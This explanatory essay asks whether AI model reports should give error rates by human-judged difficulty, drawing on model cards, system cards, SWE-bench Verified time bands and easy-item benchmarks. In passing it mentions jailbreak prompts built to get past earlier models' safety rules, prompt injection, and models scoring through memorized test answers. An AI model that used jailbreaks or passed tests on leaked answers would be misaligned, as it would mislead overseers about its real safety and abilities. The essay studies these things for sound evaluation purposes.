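# Should AI model reports disclose accuracy by human-judged difficulty?

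## What the proposal is and where it comes from

A model report is a document in which a developer or an outside evaluator describes an AI model and gives its test results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, treats "model cards", "system cards" and "safety cards" as names for this kind of document. The readers are mostly people who did not run the tests, such as a company choosing between two models or a regulator with questions about one.

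A model report usually gives only the average score for each test. Some researchers think too much is lost when only the average is reported, and want developers to break the errors down by features of the tasks. One possible feature is how hard people judge each task to be. The report would then give the average alongside the model's error rates on easy, medium and hard tasks.

### How a score is made, and what the breakdown adds

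A test is a set of items, each a question or a task. A human or automatic grader marks each response right (1) or wrong (0). Average accuracy is the sum of the marks divided by the number of items, so it doesn't show which items the model failed.

Take an invented test of 1,000 items and two invented models.

| Difficulty level | Items | Model A: wrong | Model A: error rate | Model B: wrong | Model B: error rate |
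|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 5 | 1% | 40 | 8% |
| Medium | 300 | 15 | 5% | 30 | 10% |
| Hard | 200 | 80 | 40% | 30 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |

Both models score 90%, so the average doesn't help a user choose between them. But model B fails easy items eight times as often as model A, and model A fails hard items more than twice as often as model B. Someone with a lot of routine work would probably want A, while someone with a few hard problems and the time to check the answers would probably want B.

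The average also depends on the mix of items, because it weights the accuracy at each difficulty level by that level's share of the test. For model A, this gives 0.5 × 99% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. If the error rates in the table stay the same but the mix changes to 800 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard items, model A rises to 94.7% and model B to 91.1%. With the same error rates and 200 easy, 300 medium and 500 hard items, A drops to 78.3% and B to 87.9%, which puts B ahead of A.

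Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a general limit on how much the gap between two models on a test can differ from the gap under the mix of difficulty the reader cares about. The limit is the distance between the test's mix and the reader's, multiplied by how steeply the gap can change with difficulty. So the mix doesn't affect the comparison if one model beats the other by the same margin at every level, but it can if the margin varies, as it does between A and B.

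Sun and colleagues compared the spread of difficulty in 25 popular tests with an even spread. In 10 of them, items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the range from easiest to hardest to match the even spread. They warn that readers may take the rankings from an uneven test with no stated use as neutral. They do not consider an uneven spread a fault in itself, since a test may deliberately match the mix of difficulty in some real use.

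### Whose difficulty?

Nobody has yet said where the table's "easy", "medium" and "hard" labels come from. There are at least three possible sources, and they can disagree.

Human-judged difficulty is how hard people say an item is, or expect it to be, rather than a measure of how well people do on it. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, annotators labelled items in a test on Indian financial regulation by the number of reasoning steps each required, rating 160 easy, 182 medium and 64 hard.

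Measured human difficulty is the share of people who fail an item or the time they take to answer it. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) uses measured difficulty labels from field tests in which real students answered the questions.

Model-estimated difficulty is calculated from which AI models fail an item, without any data from people. Sun and colleagues use it for their 25 tests. For most of those tests, they ran 12 language models, from small to very large, up to 32 times on each item. They argue that a plain failure rate is inadequate because it ignores which models fail, and an item that only weak models fail differs from one that strong models fail. They therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where σ is an S-shaped curve running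 from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one more unit of ability raises that chance to about 73%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures.

In *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical problems, the rank correlation between human ratings of difficulty and models' average accuracy was about −0.52. A value of −1 would mean that models always did worse on the problems people rated harder, and 0 would mean no relation. So human ratings partly predict models' accuracy, but they are far from interchangeable with difficulty measured from the models' own results. The pattern was less consistent in the financial test, where accuracy fell steadily from easy to medium to hard for only 3 of 12 models. Those labels may be at fault, since counting reasoning steps is a rather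 crude way to judge difficulty.

This disagreement also makes human judgment interesting. Suppose nearly everyone calls an item trivial and nearly every model fails it. Model-estimated difficulty would class the item as hard, so the failure would not look surprising, whereas human ratings would place the error in the easy row. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Zhou and colleagues (2024) based ReliabilityBench on this comparison, first collecting people's assessments of how hard questions were and then testing models on them.

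### Model cards and their factors

The practice of breaking down results in model reports owes much to work on fairness. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), nearly all of them at Google, proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record called a model card. They were responding to cases such as commercial face recognition that failed far more often on darker-skinned women. Users had discovered these failures only after the systems were in use.

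Their card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The breakdown comes from two of these. Under "factors", the developer names what might make performance vary. Mitchell and colleagues discuss three kinds of factor: groups of people (by age or skin type, for instance), instruments (such as the camera), and the environment (such as lighting). Under "quantitative analyses", the developer gives results for each factor and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible.

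The sample card for a smile detector shows why it is useful to report results by group. The detector wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other groups, and an overall figure would not have revealed this.

The card is also meant to include two lists, the factors that are relevant and the factors the developer actually reports, with an explanation where they differ. The example given is skin type, which matters for face detection even when no test set has labels for it. Although this provision wasn't designed with difficulty in mind, a developer could use it to state that difficulty is relevant but nobody has rated the items.

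Mitchell and colleagues do not suggest a model card entry for accuracy by human-judged difficulty, and task difficulty is not among the factors they discuss. The nearest they come is advising that test data include "challenging cases" as well as typical ones. For a model intended for one workplace, they mean people from outside its usual population, such as children or the elderly. They do not ask anyone to rate how hard the cases are, or to report results by such a rating. Nothing in the card is compulsory. Developers may tailor the sections, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's value depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

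### The 2023 guidelines

A second line of work starts from the features of tasks. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the Animal-AI competition and showed that agents with the same average score could succeed and fail on very different items. They proposed describing each item by features that, as they increase, always make success more likely or always make it less likely. Difficulty is an obvious candidate, but their method builds it from concrete features of the task instead of asking people for an overall rating.

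A year later, a group of sixteen, including several members of the first group, made a broader appeal in the journal *Science*. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) object that averages make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation, and that researchers rarely publish the item-level results from which others could work it out. On the second point, they cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full.

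Their main example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru later showed that it misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. Burnell and colleagues add that retesting the same system on light-skinned faces alone would raise its accuracy sharply. As in the invented table, the overall accuracy depends on the mix of test cases, though here the cases differ by skin type instead of difficulty.

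They offer four guidelines, here in paraphrase:

1. Wherever possible, report results in detail, with breakdowns by features of the problem that researchers suspect of affecting performance or have shown to affect it. Explain any decision to average.
2. Design tests for specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and annotate the items so that detailed analysis is possible.
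3. Publish every recorded result for every system on every item.
4. Publish the information about each item too, including its labels and annotated features.

The first guideline puts the work on whoever reports the results. The third and fourth would let outsiders do it: with item-level results and the items themselves, anyone could collect difficulty ratings afterwards and calculate the error rates without the developer's help. (Later writers have hardened the request for such data into a proposed requirement, as in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026).)

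Human-judged difficulty would qualify under the first guideline if there were reason to think it affects accuracy. So would a question's language or length, and Burnell and colleagues single out none of these. Their closest example is from breast-cancer screening, where an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had caught. Those cancers were, in effect, easy for people to find, and the researchers could not readily explain why the system missed them. But this is measured rather than judged difficulty, since the radiologists had read the scans, and Burnell and colleagues use the example to illustrate what a breakdown can uncover.

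Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that annotating every item can take a lot of labour, and that deciding which features to annotate takes time and expertise. Detailed results also need space, though they can go in an online supplement. Splitting a test into small groups makes false findings more likely. Model A's 1% in the invented table, for example, is based on only five errors. To reduce this risk, Burnell and colleagues suggest using large and varied sets of items, correcting statistically for multiple comparisons, and choosing features before seeing the results.

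Publishing item-level results means someone has to clean, document and maintain the data, and researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or beat them to a discovery. Privacy sometimes rules out publication. The group advises weighing the expense of detailed analysis against the harm a failure could do, and sees "no one-size-fits-all solution". It also makes two suggestions, neither of which mentions difficulty: funders could make the release of item-level results a condition of a grant, and breakdowns by features of the problem could be added to one existing standard for medical AI.

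### Has anyone proposed it as a required field?

The proposal builds on the 2023 guidelines but goes further in two ways. It chooses the feature, human-judged difficulty, in advance, and it makes standard in every report what the guidelines ask for only "wherever possible". Apparently, Burnell and colleagues proposed neither step, and Mitchell and colleagues were even further from doing so.

More recent designs for model reports do not take these steps either. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on reporting and proposed a form with fields for the types of input and output, languages, tests, scoring methods, prompting, safety results and outside risk assessments. The form has no field for results by difficulty. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, want readers to be able to break each score down by "split", a part of a test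 such as the algebra problems in a mathematics test. The splits they describe are by subject, programming language, test setup or type of risk, though difficulty levels would fit the scheme easily enough.

McCaslin and colleagues do include difficulty, but for a narrower purpose. Their standard calls for a sample question from each test, and a report earns full credit only if it also states whether the sample is representative in difficulty. Their example answer places one question at the 54th percentile of difficulty. The standard does not require error counts by difficulty, though a developer who can state a percentile must already have ranked the questions somehow, and would need only to group them and count the errors in each group.

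The most explicit suggestion comes from software engineering, where Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, recommend reporting performance "within difficulty quartiles", that is, separately for each quarter of the tasks from easiest to hardest. A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent has improved on hard tasks or only on those that were already easy, which are different kinds of progress. They also intend the breakdown to help users. A programmer deciding whether to trust an agent with a task could look up how it does on tasks of about that difficulty, which is more useful than its overall score.

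They present this as an application of their findings, however, and propose no rule for model reports. They also measure difficulty by predicting whether one particular AI agent would succeed at a task, rather than by human judgment. To make these predictions, they trained a statistical model on features of 45,769 programming tasks, chiefly how scattered the correct change is and how large the surrounding code base is. A task that any programmer would call simple therefore counts as hard if it resembles the ones that agent failed.

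## What model reports disclose now

Developers' own model reports contain very little data on accuracy by difficulty. Some results are public elsewhere, but most come from outside evaluators or cover a single test, and their definitions of "difficult" vary.

### Reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It is more than 200 pages long and includes over 30 capability tests. For most of these, it gives an overall score, such as 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair.

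The clearest exception is BioMysteryBench, where the model receives raw biological data and has to work out, for instance, which virus infected a sample. Anthropic groups the problems by measured human difficulty, based on independent experts' attempts to solve them. "Human Solvable" problems are those the experts solved, and "Human Difficult" problems are those no expert has solved but that have a known answer. Mythos 5.1 scored 90.3% on the first group and 44.1% on the second.

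Even this two-way split changes how models compare. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.1% on the solvable problems and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.9%, a gap small enough that it may be noise. On the difficult problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 28.8%, while Sonnet 5 scored 39.4%. In a combined average, Sonnet 5 would lead if difficult problems made up more than about a tenth of the test. Even the solvable problems take an expert, so a model's failures on them are little evidence of how it handles simple work.

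The rest of the card contains only hints of a breakdown by difficulty. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 80.2% on OfficeQA, a test of questions about old US Treasury documents, and 69.0% on OfficeQA Pro, a harder subset of 133 questions. Readers have to infer that the model did better on the remaining questions. On FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 very long engineering tasks, Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 holds up as difficulty increases, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, drops off more often on tasks of middling difficulty. This is close to what the proposal asks for, but Anthropic gives no scores by difficulty and doesn't explain who judged the difficulty.

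Results on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientific research, also suggest that a breakdown by difficulty would be useful. Fable 5.1 averaged 52.6%, but Anthropic reports that any given model solves about two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. The average therefore mostly combines tasks that a model can nearly always do with tasks that it can almost never do. A user would want to know which tasks are which, and human-judged difficulty might help to tell them apart.

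Google DeepMind's results table for Gemini 4 is plainer, with one score per model on each test. Occasionally a note limits the scores to some of a test's items, and the table usually omits results for the rest. For GraphWalks, a test of working with long inputs, the table covers only inputs of 256,000 to 1 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text), so it doesn't show how well the models handle shorter documents.

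The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have a different limitation because OpenAI made them hard on purpose. It built its main test set from real conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding well. OpenAI warns that the error rates are not representative of average use, and it repeats the warning for its tests of how the model treats users under 18. The card gives no matching figure for ordinary cases.

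This way of choosing items is closer to model-estimated difficulty than to human judgment, because it relies on earlier models' failures. It also biases comparisons between models, as OpenAI acknowledges for its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into dropping its safety rules. Two older models refused less often than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to get past earlier models.

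### SWE-bench Verified and its time bands

The fullest public breakdown by human-judged difficulty is for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software repairs taken from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a fix. Automatic tests that the model can't see then check the fix.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers screened 1,699 tasks from an older version for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Epoch AI, a research group that also runs the benchmark, says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that 93 developers did the screening, with three reviewing each task.

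The annotators also estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the annotators put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes, 52% at 15 minutes to an hour, 8% at one to four hours, and only three tasks at more than four hours.

These times are judgments of difficulty, because the annotators estimated them without timing anyone. Longer estimates correspond to larger repairs. The original fixes changed an average of 5 lines of code in the shortest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour band. The estimates may be too low, since three of the four "under 15 minutes" repairs that the evaluator METR gave to engineers took longer.

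Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a page by a company that tests models independently, has the share of tasks repaired in each band for 88 entries. A few models appear more than once because Vals AI ran them inside different software. These seven rows show the range:

| Model | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | Over 4 hours (3) | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
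| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 77% | 76% | 67% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87% | 79% | 50% | 33% | 79.6% |
| GPT 5.4 (xhigh) | 88% | 76% | 50% | 0% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 48% | 14% | 0% | 54.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56% | 36% | 5% | 33% | 41.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each repaired 398 of the 500 tasks, but they differed in which tasks they failed. Sonnet 5 failed 10 of the 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour band, and Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 21. Gemini made up the difference on shorter tasks, including six or seven more successes in the shortest band. The gap in the shortest band is small enough to be chance, but the gap on the longer tasks would matter to anyone choosing one of the two for longer repairs.

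The last column before the total is close to useless because it covers only three tasks, which limits scores to 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. GPT 5.4 repaired none of them and Mistral Large 3 repaired one, although GPT 5.4 did far better in every other band. The second-to-last band also has only 42 tasks, so one task moves a score by more than two percentage points.

The middle of the table has the opposite problem of dominating the average. Claude Opus 5 repaired 213 more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 128 of that increase came from the 15-minute-to-one-hour band. Excluding the three longest tasks, the success rate rose most in the one-to-four-hour band, from 14% to 90%, but that band is so small that it added only 32 repairs. Vals AI says the clearest differences between models appear in the 15-minute-to-one-hour band. This is true of the number of tasks repaired, but success rates differ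 more in the one-to-four-hour band.

For most models, success falls roughly in line with the engineers' time estimates, from the first band to the third. But four of the 88 entries, all among the best eight, did better on the one-to-four-hour tasks than on those under 15 minutes. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 failed 18 tasks, all of which engineers had expected to take less than an hour. The lack of failures on longer tasks could easily be chance, since 18 failures spread at random over the 500 tasks would put fewer than two among the 45 longest. Even so, the estimates no longer predicted which repairs this model would get wrong.

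A model's accuracy also depends on the software around it. Vals AI ran most models in a minimal setup that gave them only a command line. In that setup, GPT 5.5 completed 92% of the shortest tasks, which were the easiest, compared with 86% and 87% in two other setups.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the test

By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts.

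They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions that differed in some detail from the original. One task, for example, is to change how a tool reads Python code, but its tests look for a function with a particular name that the description never mentions, so a model could fix the problem properly and still fail. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for features that weren't in the description. The last seven had various other faults.

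The 82 flawed tasks OpenAI found make up 16% of the test, not counting any flaws among the 362 tasks it didn't audit. That share is higher than outsiders had expected. Brand and Denain inspected 40 tasks that the five leading systems had all failed, and estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the whole test was invalid. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed".

OpenAI's second objection was that models had been trained on the answers, since the repairs are public and developers train models on public code. To test what models had memorized, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description left out, and the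 model's written reasoning shows it recalling that setting from the project's later history.

Together, the two problems make the high scores of 2026 hard to interpret. If nobody could fairly solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. Seventeen entries in Vals AI's table exceed that. Some models may have guessed what the tests required, but OpenAI's evidence suggests that memorization is at least part of the explanation.

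Both problems affect the time bands as well as the average. An engineer who estimates 15 minutes for a repair is judging the repair, not the odds of guessing a hidden function name. If a model fails because it guesses wrong, the table shows an error on an easy task, the kind of error that a breakdown by human-judged difficulty is meant to reveal. Leaked solutions can raise accuracy on hard tasks, because a model can pass a "four-hour" task by reproducing a memorized answer. OpenAI did not report how the flawed tasks were spread across the bands, so the published figures can't be corrected for either effect.

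### Tiers, skill levels and hours of work

SWE-bench Verified got its difficulty labels as a by-product of screening, but other evaluators have built difficulty levels into their tests from the start. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of hard mathematics, has tiers set by experts, and Tier 4 is the hardest. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the figure as 98%.

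A result for the top tier is much more informative than an average over all the tiers would be, since it shows that models can now solve problems chosen to be too hard for them. But a model's score of 97.6% on the hardest problems doesn't show how often it makes mistakes on the easier tiers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sorts cybersecurity tasks by the skill a person would need, with levels such as apprentice and expert. This may be the easiest kind of label for non-specialists to understand, because it relates each task to a familiar kind of worker. It is also rather loose, since two experts may differ widely in what they find hard.

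OpenAI has measured the difficulty of its own research tasks by how long they would take a person. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks they were given, up from 23% in March. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. That difference is larger than the change from March to October, so the time a task would take a person leaves out a good deal about how likely the agents are to complete it.

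These figures describe work that OpenAI's staff gave to the agents, which makes them more realistic than a fixed test. But staff presumably learn what the agents are good at and delegate accordingly. If they began delegating harder work, the success rate could fall even if the agents had improved.

### What else is missing

Published results lack many things besides a breakdown by difficulty. Reuel and colleagues, whose Evaluation Cards would let readers split scores into parts, also used their system to audit public results. They collected 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 tests and checked each test's documentation against a list of 28 fields. The median test had information for 10.7% of the fields. Scores were always reported, but usually without the context a reader needs to interpret them.

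The settings behind a score were missing even more often. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run was not public. The maximum output length was missing in 95.6% of cases. No result from tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, included the limits on the run.

These gaps would undermine a breakdown by difficulty if developers added one to their current reports. Long tasks are the most likely to hit a limit on output or steps, and evaluators may count the unfinished attempt as wrong, as Anthropic does on OfficeQA. A high error rate on hard items could therefore come from a tight limit or a lack of ability, and readers who don't know the limit can't tell which.

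Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairs of model and test for which both a developer and an outside evaluator had published results. For these pairs, the outside evaluators disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers disclosed none. For 98.2% of all pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so independent checks are scarce. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. An error rate of 2% on easy items would be smaller than many of these differences.

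### The limit of ability or reliability on easy work

Nearly all the results by difficulty published so far focus on the hardest problems, such as FrontierMath's Tier 4, BioMysteryBench's unsolved problems and OfficeQA Pro. These results help researchers track the hardest things a model can do. They are less useful to a company that plans to give a model thousands of routine jobs and wants to know how often it will fail at simple ones.

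Evaluators also tend to retire tests once scores approach 100%. Vals AI no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new models because the scores have bunched up near the top, and OpenAI dropped two of its tests for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) for the same reason. This makes sense for ranking the best models, since a test they all pass can't separate them. But a test also becomes useful for finding rare failures on easy work when scores get that high.

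Vals AI's column for repairs under 15 minutes comes closest to a published figure for reliability on easy work. Claude Opus 5 failed three or four of the 194 tasks in that column. At a true failure rate of 2%, a company making 10,000 small repairs would get about 200 bad ones, so it matters a lot whether those few failures were real or came from faulty tests. Newer tests have faults too. When Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, it found valid solutions that the hidden tests had rejected. It also had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in a physics test before using the test.

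Audits of this kind start with the tasks that models fail, which is reasonable when the concern is that a test underrates the best models. False successes matter more to a buyer who cares about routine work. Brand and Denain point out that a repair can pass all of SWE-bench Verified's tests and still introduce a bug that those tests don't cover. OpenAI's audit could not have measured how often this happens on easy tasks, because it left out every task that o3 solved consistently.

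## Errors on tasks that people find easy

The main argument for reporting errors by human-judged difficulty is that strong models still fail at things people expect them to get right, and an average hides this. If models failed only on hard items, a reader could guess most of the breakdown from the average and a rough idea of the test. At least two large studies have looked for errors on easy items, one in 2024 with models that are now obsolete and one in November 2026 with current models, and both found them. It is less clear whether human difficulty helps predict a model's errors, because the two studies' results seem to conflict.

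### Zhou and colleagues' 32 models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. Fifteen had extra training to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

The models took five sets of items, chosen to range from trivial to nearly impossible:

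| Test set | Task | Items | Basis for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How obscure the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | People's ratings |
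| Transforms | Reformat or edit information, such as a list of drugs | 730 | Length of the text and how much of it must change |

Zhou and colleagues gave the models every item in 15 phrasings, drawn from or inspired by textbooks, exams and the internet, because a model may get an item right in one wording and wrong in another. They collected about 4.2 million answers and sorted them automatically into correct, incorrect and "avoidant". Avoidant answers include refusals, evasions and output that doesn't answer the question.

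To put the five sets on one scale, the researchers asked people how hard they expected items to be and tested how well people did on them. For each set except science, the researchers picked the feature that best matched people's expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum, and converted it to a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35, a seven-letter anagram about 50, and finding the largest city within 27 km of Toronto about 92. Outside the science set, an item's difficulty therefore comes from a formula fitted to people's expectations, not from ratings of that item.

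Models got fewer items right as expected difficulty rose, and the correlation was high everywhere except for BLOOM on addition. But no level of difficulty was reliably free of errors. The one real exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% even on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium or high difficulty and showed no clear gain on easy ones.

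A model's accuracy can correlate strongly with human-judged difficulty even if the model fails many easy tasks, because the correlation measures how accuracy changes with difficulty, not how high it is on easy tasks. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 70% of easy items, 40% of medium items and 10% of hard items right follows the human difficulty ranking perfectly but still fails 30% of the easy items. A model report that gave only the correlation would omit this, so the error rates are worth including too.

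Zhou and colleagues also propose a single number for this pattern, called difficulty concordance. It is highest when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it, so a user knows exactly where to stop trusting the model. They suggest that researchers calculate this and five other measures for any new model, and "strongly recommend" adding a detailed breakdown of the results. This is close to the reporting proposal, but they address it to researchers and don't suggest a standard format for developers.

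Training models to follow instructions led them to give more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they now answered questions they would previously have avoided. GPT-4 avoided hardly any. In *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, Moros-Daval (2025) says that models lack a "safe operating area", in which a model either answers correctly or declines to answer. Moros-Daval, who worked on the 2024 study, is developing rules for when a model should say it doesn't know. The rules take difficulty into account, because refusing a trivial question is more of a nuisance than refusing one that nobody expects the model to answer.

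An error count that combines refusals with wrong answers can hide a difference in risk. If two models each fail 10% of easy items, one by refusing and the other by giving plausible wrong answers, the second is much more dangerous to someone who doesn't check its answers.

### Whether people notice the wrong answers

Errors on easy items would do less harm if users caught them. In a second study, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' answers and asked them to mark each one correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The worst outcome was a wrong answer that the person marked as correct.

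Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only items with few wrong answers and even fewer that readers failed to notice. Anagrams are simple to check because you can compare the letters of a proposed word. It is much harder to check whether a city is the largest within 27 km of Toronto. People did not become more suspicious as items got harder. They could tell that an item was hard, but they often accepted a wrong answer to it. According to Futurism, participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of the answers.

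Users who can't reliably spot errors need to know beforehand how common they are on tasks like their own.

Most participants in both studies were not experts in the subjects tested, which pushes many items towards the top of the difficulty scale. The Toronto question might have scored well below 92 if geographers had judged its difficulty. A hospital or an engineering firm would presumably want to know what its own staff find easy, and the general public's expectations could be a poor guide to that.

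The study also left out models that use outside tools and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. The examples show that the problem persisted but not how common it was, and those models are now out of date too.

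### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on current models. A team at Google DeepMind and Google Cloud built the test, which contains only easy items. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

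The test has 544 items in 136 families of four. Each family has an original item, the "seed", and three variants with different names, wording or layout but the same logic. More than half of the items include an image.

Reviewers accepted a seed only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise, and would make a leading model look absurd for failing it. This is a kind of human-judged difficulty with only one level, since every question is meant to be easy. Four people then tried each seed with pen and paper, without calculators, search engines or AI. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of the four could solve its seed. This removed 64 of 315 families, so the reviewers had underestimated the difficulty of about a fifth of the seeds they accepted. A check for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and similar faults removed another 115 families.

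### How the consistency score works

Kelly and colleagues tested whether a model succeeds every time, which matters when nobody will check its work. They ran each model six times on each item. Their main measure, "family pass^4", estimates the chance that a model would get all four items in a family right on four tries each, which means 16 correct answers in a row.

The calculation starts with one item. There are 15 ways to choose four tries out of six, and the score is the share of those choices in which all four tries are correct. If *c* of the six tries are correct, the score is C(*c*,4)/15, where C(*c*,4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from the correct ones:

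| Correct tries out of 6 | Choices of four that are all correct | Score for the item |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 of 15 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 of 15 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 of 15 | 1/15 |
| 3 or fewer | 0 of 15 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores of the four items gives the score for the family, and the model's result is the average over all 136 families.

Suppose a model tries each of the four items in a family six times and makes one error. It has answered correctly on 23 of 24 tries, or 95.8%, but its family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or about 33%. If it makes one error on each of two items, it has 22 of 24 tries right, and its family score drops to 1/9. If it fails one item on all six tries, its family score is zero, however well it does on the other three.

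The effect on the results is large. These are eight of the 18 models in the main comparison:

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 4 tries at an item | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
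| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models score between 96% and 98% on one try, but they average 85.8% when all 16 tries must succeed. The difference between models also grows. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on the family score.

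Some of this drop is arithmetic, since requiring 16 successes in a row magnifies a small error rate. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of failing each try, it would get through 16 tries only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it mostly fails the same items. Its score barely changes between one try and four tries at the same item, which suggests that it consistently fails roughly a dozen of the 544 items and is dependable on the rest. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by contrast, often gets an item right on one try and wrong on the next. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from items a model always fails and half from items it sometimes fails.

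A user can catch an occasional slip by running the model several times and comparing the answers, but this doesn't help with an item the model always gets wrong. The family score combines both kinds of error, so it should be shown with the other columns.

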